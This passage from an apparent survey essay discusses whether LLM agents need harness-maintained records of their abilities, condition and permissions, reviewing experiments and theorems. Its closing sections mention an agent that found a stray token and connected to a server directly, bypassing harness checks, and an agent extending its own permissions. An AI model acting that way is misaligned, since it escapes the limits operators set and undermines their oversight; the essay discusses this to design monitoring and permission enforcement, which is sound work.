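Afterwards the harness updates the record p of the agent that did the task to p + 0.1(r − p), where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one example, the coding agent receives a task that combines programming with probability. Its stated confidence is 0.45 and its record in mathematics is 0.27, so its score is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.38. The task goes to the reasoning agent, which scores 0.72. If the coding agent had done the task, a success would have raised its record to 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.343, and a failure would have lowered it to 0.243.

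This update is a kind of moving average, so the record can follow a change in ability but never becomes precise. If an agent's true success rate is 0.5, the record still varies with a standard deviation of about 0.11 after thousands of tasks.

If the two sources differ by more than 0.3, the harness also raises the threshold by a fifth of the difference. For example, if the coding agent states a confidence of 0.8 on a mathematics task, its score is 0.588 but the threshold rises to 0.606, so it hands the task over. An agent whose record on a type of task is below one sixth hands over every task of that type that the dispatcher gives it, even if it states 100% confidence. It then has few chances to improve its record.

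Wang and Shu tested the system on 700 tasks of their own.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 82.4% |
| Records frozen | 79.2% |
| Weight of 0.9 on stated confidence, 0.1 on the record | 78.7% |
| Stated confidence removed | 78.1% |
| Handover removed | 77.3% |
| All self-assessment replaced by a fixed confidence | 75.6% |
| Majority vote of the three agents | 77.1% |
| One GPT-4 agent | 65.3% |

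Freezing the records lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and removing stated confidence lowered it by 4.3. No version removed only the records. The closest version put a weight of 0.9 on stated confidence, and its accuracy was 3.7 points lower. Accuracy was highest with a weight of 0.6, but with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 the agent got only about four to six fewer tasks right out of 700.

These differences are weak evidence because each comes from a single run. With 700 tasks, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points if the runs are independent, so chance could explain the loss from freezing the records. GPT-4 also wrote the tasks that the GPT-4 agents solved. The harness updated the records by comparing each answer with the benchmark's solution, if it had one, and agents in real use seldom get feedback that quick or reliable.

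Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Without handover, each agent does whatever the dispatcher gives it, which appears to be the same as the baseline in which agents take turns. Yet the version without handover scored 77.3% and the baseline scored 61.8%, and Wang and Shu do not explain the difference. They also report 1,382 calls to the model, although one separate confidence rating and one attempt per task would alone require 1,400. The study is therefore more useful as a clear design for combining the two sources than as a measurement of how much each contributes.

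### Self-monitoring in a game of Battleship

In MetaCogAgent, the record and the model's judgement contribute to the same score. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, instead added the parts of a harness one at a time. Their agents played Battleship on an 8 × 8 grid with 14 ship squares, 40 shots, up to 15 questions and unreliable observations. Each version played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards.

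| Player | Games won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 27 | 50.0% |
| With planning added | 40 | 74.1% |
| With confidence tracking added, self-revision off | 31 | 57.4% |
| The same, self-revision on | 30 | 55.6% |
| The same, with a language model able to write revisions | 29 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 16 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 42 | 77.8% |

The belief tracker maintains 500 possible arrangements of the ships and fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. Planning previews each shot or question and favors those that should narrow down the arrangements most. Neither part uses a language model. Planning brought the largest gain, but it uses a model of the board, so the gain is evidence that an explicit model of the world helps, rather than an explicit model of the agent.

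The self-model begins with confidence tracking. The harness measures how far the agent's predictions were from what happened and how well calibrated they were, keeps a moving average of each error, and computes

confidence = 1 − (average prediction error + average calibration error)/2.

Each new turn has a weight of one quarter in the averages. For example, averages of 0.3 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.75. If the errors on the next turn are 0.8 and 0.4, the averages rise to 0.425 and 0.25, and confidence falls to 0.66. The agent changes its search policy if confidence stays below the default threshold of 0.72 for at least two turns and a preview shows that a different policy would do better.

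Turning on self-revision changed the result by one game, from 31 wins to 30. The larger drop, from 40 wins to 31, came when this layer was added with self-revision off. Adding the layer also changed the rules for asking questions, and the average number of questions fell from 11.9 to 8.0 per game. Jung and Son therefore don't attribute the drop in wins to self-monitoring.

The average change is near zero because gains on some boards offset losses on others. Changes in a combined measure of targeting accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from a fall of 0.148 on one board to a rise of 0.140 on another. Revision helped when the agent remained uncertain for several turns and hurt when a brief dip in confidence would have passed by itself. Jung and Son conclude that the mechanism works but needs a better trigger. This is plausible, but with three games per board, some of these differences could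 be due to chance.

The study also can't rule out a meaningful benefit from self-monitoring. With 54 games per version, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. Battleship suits explicit calculation unusually well, because a program can list the possible ship arrangements and estimate their probabilities. Even so, GPT-5-mini won about as many games without any of the harness's structure, though it had to be called on every turn.

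### Language models as managers of other systems

A MAPE-K loop already keeps an explicit record of the system it manages, so it is a natural place to test how a language model uses such a record. In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Kara, Mate and colleagues compared two arrangements. In the first, conventional software monitors the system and carries out changes, while a language model analyzes and plans. In the second, the model runs the whole loop, calling tools to read the system's status, metrics and history and to make changes.

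They tested both on a simulated sensor network, which has to save energy without losing too many data packets. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B running the whole loop, the network lost 6.5% of packets, compared with 11.4% under rules written by experts. But it used about 12% more energy (20.6 units against 18.4), so neither was better overall. A network that never adapted had some of the lowest packet loss and some of the highest energy use.

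The second test simulated a malware outbreak, in which cutting connections slows the infection but makes the network less useful. The models running the whole loop kept about 90% of the machines healthy, versus 81% for the expert rules. With Qwen, the network kept 80% of its possible connections, versus 89% under the rules.

The two arrangements differed more in speed and in how often the models proposed invalid actions.

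| Measure | Expert rules | Model inside the loop | Model running the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per decision | 2 milliseconds | 1–9 seconds | 11–45 seconds |
| Invalid actions, sensor network, Qwen | 0% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Invalid actions, sensor network, Ministral | 0% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| Invalid actions, malware, Qwen | 0% | 43.5% | 90.0% |
| Invalid actions, malware, Ministral | 0% | 61.8% | 86.3% |

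A separate program blocked invalid actions, which were typically attempts to raise a transmitter above its maximum power or to cut a connection that a machine needed to stay on the network. Kara and colleagues suspect that when a model runs the whole loop, the limits in the tool descriptions compete with a growing transcript. When a limit matters, they suggest repeating it with each reading, for instance "power: 12/15 (at max)". The experiments with Claude Mythos 5 also showed that a reminder worked best immediately before a decision.

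Both arrangements could read the state of the system, so neither relied on the model's self-knowledge alone. The study therefore tests the value of an explicit decision structure more than the value of a self-model. The comparison of structures is also partly confounded, because Kara and colleagues describe giving worked examples from the expert rules only to the model inside the loop. The models were also small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

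Studies of two other language-model managers leave the same question open, because each study tested one arrangement. According to Kara and colleagues, an earlier design called MSE-K replaces analysis and planning with a single call to a language model, and another design gives each of several agents its own loop.

*POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) went further by letting the manager learn from its own decisions. The system stores past actions and their results, predicts the effects of new actions, and uses a second language model, the meta-learner, to revise the first model's instructions. In the paper's running example, the meta-learner finds that servers tend to have problems at about 80% load, so it lowers the warning level from 90% to 80% and the manager adds a server earlier.

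On a simulated website, removing the meta-learner reduced the overall score from 5,294 to 3,904 and raised the share of late responses from 6.0% to 18.2%. This suggests that learning from a record of past decisions helps. Removing the model's tools for consulting the record and testing its predictions barely changed the score (5,273), but in that version the harness supplied the same information automatically, so the model still had it.

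The way information reaches the model may also matter. Without the meta-learner, the system scored 4,846 when the harness supplied the information and 3,904 when the model had to request it. Pandey and colleagues repeated only some of their experiments, so chance may account for part of this difference.

A separate program can also keep the record of an agent's behaviour. One such program, VIGIL (Cruz, 2025), reads another agent's log, scores each event by fixed rules, halves the weight of each score every 12 hours, and proposes changes to the agent's instructions or code. In the one case study, an agent told users that their reminders were set before the server had confirmed it, by an average of 97 seconds, and VIGIL proposed waiting for the confirmation. Cruz built the agent for the test, used a log of 12 events, and did not compare VIGIL with other ways of finding the fault.

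### Removing only the record

To measure what a self-model contributes, researchers have to remove it and leave everything else in place. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) did this for an agent's record of its own context. Their harness, VISTA, divides the context into blocks and shows the model a dashboard listing each block's size, age and status, along with the space remaining. The model can move a block into a file, leaving a short summary in its place, and read the exact text back later. The harness rebuilds the dashboard after every tool result.

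The researchers then removed the dashboard but kept the tools for storing and recovering blocks. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 38 with the dashboard and 28 without it. Rewording the interface or presenting the same information in another format made almost no difference. Without the dashboard, the model stored blocks 255 times and read them back only 57 times. With it, the model stored blocks 69 times and read them back 105 times.

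An agent that can't see block sizes stores too much. Suppose it has to free 30,000 tokens, and its context contains one old log of that size and 19 blocks of 5,000 tokens that it will need later. If it can see the sizes, it stores only the log. If it chooses blocks at random, it will store about five useful blocks on average before it has freed enough space. Real models can judge size somewhat from the text itself, but when Xu and colleagues asked four models to estimate the total size of their context without the dashboard, the median errors ranged from 43% to 84%.

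A difference of ten tasks out of 75 could be due to chance, but the dashboard also helped on two other benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research over many documents, the agent answered 58.0% of questions correctly with the dashboard and 50.0% without it. On GAIA, which tests general assistance, it answered 73.3% correctly with the dashboard and 68.5% without it. Together these results are good evidence that maintaining a record of an agent's condition can improve its work. A record of its abilities may help less, because the harness has to estimate them from past results.

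Training can partly replace the dashboard. On BrowseComp-Plus, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 13.3%. The dashboard and instructions for using it raised its score to 20.0% without training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 27.3% with context tools alone and to 31.3% with the full interface. During training, the model also became better at judging the state of its context without the dashboard. After training on GAIA instead, the model scored only 17.3% on BrowseComp-Plus with context tools alone and 21.3% with the full interface, so most of the benefit of training did not carry over to a different kind of task.

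*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is the closest equivalent experiment for a record of ability. It measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subject areas and classified an area as weak for a model if the model scored below its own median there. The models then worked on 597 tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills. They could answer each part themselves, use a tool or hand it over. The table shows how often the models answered parts in their weak areas themselves and got them wrong.

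| Condition | Average failure rate in weak areas |
|---|---|
| No scores | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| The model also receives instructions for using them | 51.4% |
| An outside program enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Showing models their scores made no measurable difference, but adding instructions helped moderately. Performance improved most when a program used the scores to make decisions in the model's place. Wang concludes that the main problem is acting on self-knowledge rather than having it.

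The last result partly follows from how Wang measured failure. The program hands over parts in weak areas, and the measure counts only the model's own failures in those areas. If the program handed over every such part, the failure rate would be zero even if the scores were meaningless. The model would not have failed in 38.7% of the handovers. The benefit also depends on who receives the work. When the receiver answered 50.2% of the parts correctly, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a smaller but more informative gain.

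The result for models that only saw their scores seems to conflict with the study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, in which a sentence about past accuracy strongly affected when models asked for help. That sentence gave the accuracy for the case at hand, immediately before the decision, whereas models in Wang's test had to connect scores for whole subject areas to the parts of each task. This may explain the different results, but nobody has compared the two formats directly. Wang also measured the scores once beforehand and did not update them, and the only proprietary frontier model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

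### An experiment that would isolate the self-model

A better experiment would keep the model, tools and tasks the same and change only the record of ability and how the agent uses it.

| Condition | Information the model receives | Who decides on handovers |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Task only | Model |
| Own record | Its current success rates | Model |
| Wrong record | Another agent's success rates in the same format | Model |
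| Frozen record | Its success rates from before a change | Model |
| Enforced record | Task only | Harness, from the current success rates |
| Corrected confidence | Task only | Harness, from the model's confidence, adjusted using past results |

Giving an agent another agent's record serves as a placebo, because a table of success rates might make a model more careful whatever the numbers are. If the agent did as well with that record as with its own, the content of the record would not explain the improvement. *DecisionBench* (2026) has a similar design for records of other agents' abilities. A coordinating agent sees either only the names of the agents it can delegate to or their profiles in a fixed format. One kind of profile comes from public sources and another from measured results, which helps separate the effect of the content from that of the format.

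To measure the value of keeping the record up to date, the researchers could take away a tool or replace the underlying model halfway through the experiment, then compare the frozen record with one that continues to update. Yang recommends tests with swapped tools and outdated capability records. Upreti and colleagues suggest varying the difficulty of tasks and including impossible ones, which would show whether an agent notices that a task is beyond it even when it has a good record on that kind of task.

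Comparing the enforced record with corrected confidence would test the explicit record directly against emergent self-knowledge, because the harness would apply the same threshold to both. Another condition could combine them, as MetaCogAgent does. If the combination did no better than corrected confidence alone, the separate success rates would add nothing to the model's own estimates. The researchers would have to fit the correction on earlier tasks, so that neither method could use the outcomes it was predicting.

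The score should penalise requests for help as well as errors. Suppose each request adds one penalty point and each error adds four. Over 100 tasks, an agent that makes 10 errors and asks for help 20 times gets 60 points. An agent that always asks for help makes no errors but gets 100 points. Counting only errors would favour the second agent.

The experiment would also need more tasks than most of these studies used. It would need about 1,100 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 75% to 80%. Giving every condition the same tasks would reduce this number, because differences in difficulty would largely cancel out. The tasks should also include several kinds of work that the agent does well and several that it does badly. If it succeeded equally often at every kind, even a perfect record of its success rates would not help it choose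 which tasks to hand over.

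## Whether a capable agent needs a separate model of itself

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for giving agents a separate self-model rests partly on an argument with three premises:

1. Acting well when failure is costly requires estimates of one's own ability and condition.
2. A trained model's own estimates of these things are unreliable.
3. A record that the harness maintains supplies better ones.

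If all three hold, and the record is worth the cost of maintaining it, an agent that does costly work should have one.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seems to support the claim that acting well requires a model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies regulators that keep outcomes steady despite disturbances, as an airport's control tower does when it snows. It measures success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

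Suppose demand on a website is high or low with equal probability, and a regulator runs one server or two. Pages load slowly only if demand is high and one server is running. If the regulator runs two servers at low demand and tosses a coin at high demand, pages load slowly 25% of the time, and the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If it always runs two servers at high demand, the entropy falls to zero. Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that chooses randomly between actions with different outcomes in the same state can always lower the entropy by sticking to one of them. Choosing randomly between actions with the same outcome only adds complexity. The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by calling the regulator a model of the system.

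This is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that always runs two servers is also optimal, and its action is a constant function of demand, so it counts as a model of demand even though it contains no information about demand. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out. Low entropy also means only that outcomes are steady, so a regulator that made every page load slowly would score just as well.

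Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but called them "unnecessarily complex". They also allowed that a model might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", so even by their account, nobody has to build the model as a separate part.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They showed that an observer can always interpret such a regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. The beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can credit it with one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere it will stay open. The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, as an animal regulates its body temperature, but even then the model is of the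 environment and not of the system itself.

### What general agents contain

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. In their setting, taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, and on every one it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

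|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent goals that force a choice. Suppose a command works 70% of the time and the agent will try it ten times. Before starting, the agent must commit to getting either at most k successes or more than k. An optimal agent commits to "more than k" when k is 6 or less and to "at most k" when k is 7 or more. An observer can infer from this switch that the command's success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Longer goals give more precise estimates. For a command that works half the time and an agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent, the maximum error is 0.10 with goals of 101 steps and 0.03 with goals of 1,001 steps.

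The result depends on planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that if every goal concerns only the next state, even an optimal agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

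The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state and never acts randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required good performance only on average.

Richens and colleagues show that the agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its choices determine one. Similarly, somebody could work out a gambler's probabilities from a complete list of the gambler's bets, even if the gambler never wrote a probability down. They caution that this does not establish how the agent uses the model, for example whether it plans with it. The model also need not be stored in a form that an operator can inspect or correct. The result therefore supports emergent knowledge of the world but gives no reason to expect an explicit model.

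### From the world to the self

Some facts about an agent fit the theorem easily, such as how often its export tool fails, which is a transition probability. The agent's skill fits less easily, because P describes what follows an action, not how likely the agent is to choose the right one.

Richens and colleagues use the example of a robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. Suppose the best possible robot would complete the repair 90% of the time and this robot only 40%, while either could find an engineer 60% of the time. This robot should fetch the engineer. But the theorem compares it with the best robot, so this choice gives it a failure rate of one third (1 − 0.6/0.9). A researcher who assumed a low failure rate would conclude from the same choice that the repair is hard for any robot. With this method, the researcher cannot tell whether the robot knows its own weakness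 or is wrong about the machine.

Nayebi's results on memory extend more naturally to the self. Suppose the coding agent has to bet on whether its next migration will succeed. Migrations succeed 80% of the time when the agent has write access and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and the two cases are equally common. The latest message looks the same in both cases, but an earlier one revealed whether the agent has access. An agent that remembers this can win 80% of its bets, while one that doesn't will win 50% however it bets. An agent that wins more than half must therefore retain some information about its own condition.

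Whether an agent needs a separate model of itself depends on its tasks. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) similarly reports that a small recurrent network sustained a representation of itself only when that representation was causally useful.

Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator has to store a proper estimate. Information arrives before the decision, memory is limited, and the regulator could later face many different problems. These conditions can also apply to an agent's knowledge of its own ability. Suppose the coding agent finishes 20 database tasks in spring, and in summer an operator offers it a migration and states the cost of failure. If the agent should act only when its chance of success is above 40% at that cost, it should accept with an estimate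 of 47% and hand the task over with an estimate of 29%. Because the agent can't know the cost in advance, it has to store the estimate rather than a yes-or-no decision. If there is plenty of storage, though, the harness can keep all 20 transcripts and work out an estimate when it needs one. The proof also doesn't depend on whether the memory is a table, a notes file or part of a neural network.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give another reason for self-knowledge: other agents respond to what they expect an agent to do. For example, an engineer may check a migration less carefully if they expect the agent to do it well. To predict how careful the check will be, the agent has to predict its own behaviour. In their framework, one model predicts both the agent's actions and its surroundings, so the agent has a self-model, but not a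 separate one.

Some agents do not need self-knowledge at all. An agent that always asks before deleting a table protects the database regardless of its ability, much as the regulator that always runs two servers prevents slow pages. The drawback is that some of these reviews are unnecessary. An agent therefore needs self-knowledge to act well only when the right action depends on its own state and a rule that is safe in every state would be too wasteful.

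### Whether training will make the record unnecessary

Models may not always judge themselves poorly. Barkan and colleagues found that in one model family, Claude, the more capable models were less overconfident, and Hathidara showed that training can improve an agent's estimates. If Nayebi is right, further progress will depend on what training rewards.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 40% chance on the rest. The table shows its average score per task under two scoring rules. The second gives 1 point for a success, −3 for a failure and 0 for a handover.

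| Behaviour | Counting successes only | With a penalty for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts everything | 0.65 | −0.40 |
| Attempts only the 90% tasks | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Hands over everything | 0 | 0 |

If only successes count, the model should attempt every task, and self-knowledge about which tasks it will probably fail doesn't raise its score. With the penalty for failure, this self-knowledge adds 0.30 points per task. Developers can therefore train for better self-knowledge, which may make a separate record of ability less valuable.

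Greater capability may not remove the need for a separate record of past outcomes. People give more capable models harder work, so many important decisions will still concern tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where its estimates can be far off, as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's were for the geometry conjectures. But a separate record may do no better on new kinds of work, since it starts with no outcomes for them.

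The other, more fundamental reason is that models' weights can't contain their current permissions, budget and progress, however good the models become at judging their abilities.

### Records that age, and Brooks's alternative

A common objection to maintained records is that engineers design them around a particular model's weaknesses, which the next model may not have. In the Battleship study, GPT-5-mini alone won about as many games as the best version of the elaborate harness.

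The objection is partly about time. Suppose a record of ability takes 40 hours to set up for each new model. In the earlier example, where a review takes 15 minutes and an error loses an hour, an agent that overestimates its chances by 0.15 wastes an average of 0.09 × 15 = 1.35 minutes per task. Even if the record eliminated this waste, the agent would have to do about 1,800 tasks to save the 40 hours spent on setup. With an overestimate of 0.25, it would have to do 640. An agent that does ten migrations a month would be running on a new model long before then.

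One reply is that a record's contents go out of date sooner than its structure. A new model still has a budget, a list of tools and some rate of success at migrations, so the fields remain useful. The harness can also give old results less weight. Suppose the old model succeeded at one of five migrations and its replacement succeeds at four of its first five. Counting all ten equally gives an estimated chance of success of (5 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.50. Giving each old result a weight of one fifth raises the estimate to (0.2 + 4 + 1)/(1 + 5 + 2) = 0.65, and ignoring the old results gives 0.71. Conant and Ashby also noted that a changing system needs a model that changes with it.

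The roboticist Rodney Brooks, author of *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), challenged the use of stored models in general. In Richens and colleagues' summary, he held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from continual sensing and acting without explicit representations. Critics often took him to reject all representation, but passages in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* describe his target as the narrower assumption in traditional AI that a system needs an objective model with every entity "tracked and identified over time".

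For an agent, Brooks's approach means checking a fact when it matters instead of remembering it. This is often better than relying on a record, which may be a week out of date. For example, the agent can query the server just before a deletion to see which database it is connected to. It can also test its ability to do a migration by trying it on a disposable copy. A successful trial with the same data and software is much stronger evidence than one success in five earlier migrations.

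Richens and colleagues regard their theorem as an answer to Brooks, because it shows that a general agent has to learn a model of the world whether or not anyone builds one. The theorem is a good argument against hoping to avoid models altogether, but it gives an engineer who prefers checks to stored records little reason to change, because the model can remain implicit.

The better reply is that an agent cannot check everything. A trial on a copy won't show how customers' requests will interfere with the live migration, and an agent can't send a real email as a trial, because the recipient will read it. Checking the present state may not reveal the past either. If a table has the right number of rows, the agent still may not know whether it or a colleague moved them. The agent also can't discover what it is permitted to do by trying things, because a working access token, like the one at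 PocketOS, shows only what it is able to do.

### An agent that nobody can check

The argument so far would weaken if models' self-knowledge became accurate. Suppose a model predicts its exact chance of success before each task, always keeps track of its progress, and reports both truthfully, but nobody can verify any of this.

This agent might tell an engineer that a migration has a 97% chance of success. Overconfident agents say similar things, so the engineer can't tell from the answer alone that this one deserves trust. The engineer can check a record of 97 successes in 100 comparable migrations if it links each migration to its test results. Someone who takes over halfway through or investigates a later accident needs the same kind of evidence. The record is useful to these engineers even if it adds nothing to what the agent knows.

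People might instead extract a model from the agent's choices, which Richens and colleagues suggest as a way to make capable agents safer. Their method works even when the agent's internal activations are inaccessible, but the number of questions it requires grows roughly as n|A||S|², where n is the number of steps in the goal, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 50 steps, five actions and 20 states, this comes to about 100,000 questions, and a real computer system has far more states. The method also assumes that the agent chooses in the test as it would in real use. Finally, it recovers a model of the world, whereas the engineer wants to know about the agent.

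An observer's interpretation is no substitute for an explicit self-model either, because different observers can attribute different beliefs to the same system, as Virgo and colleagues stress. If an engineer and an auditor disagree about what an agent was permitted to do, they need one document that both can read.

Permissions strengthen the argument because they are not facts about ability. Suppose the agent knows it can delete the old tables without any risk to the new ones. An accountant may still need the old tables until Friday. Somebody with authority over the database has to decide whether the agent may delete them, and the agent's self-knowledge cannot replace that decision.

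The agent must also be unable to change the record of that decision. If it can extend its own permissions whenever it judges this safe, its limits depend on the judgement they were supposed to constrain. SARSI therefore takes the authoritative entries for permissions from outside the language model. This reason for a separate record would remain even if models' self-knowledge became perfect. But it supports a smaller record than Yang's eleven fields, since a list of permissions and a log of outcomes would meet most of the need.

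### When the record is false or the agent ignores it

A record that people can read may still be wrong, and an engineer who sees a neat table of successes may skip a review that would have found the mistake. A readable record helps only if somebody compares it with the evidence, though they don't have to check every entry. If 5% of the entries are false, checking 60 at random will find at least one false entry 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The engineer can then trace the error to the program that wrote it, whereas a false belief in a model's weights is much harder to find and correct.

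The agent may also act on something other than the record. In *MIRROR*, showing models their own scores did not reduce their failures in weak areas. A task record could correctly list a database as live while the model still treats it as a test copy. An operator who reads only the record will then expect the wrong behaviour. A monitoring program can catch some of these cases by comparing the agent's actions with the record. For example, it can raise an alarm when an agent connected to a live database runs a command meant for test copies.

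The harness can enforce permissions without the agent's cooperation by checking the record itself and refusing any action the record does not allow. This works only for actions that go through the harness. An agent that finds a stray token, as the one at PocketOS did, can contact the server directly. Operators therefore have to keep the production database's password out of every file the agent can read and give it only to a program that checks the agent's permissions before each connection.
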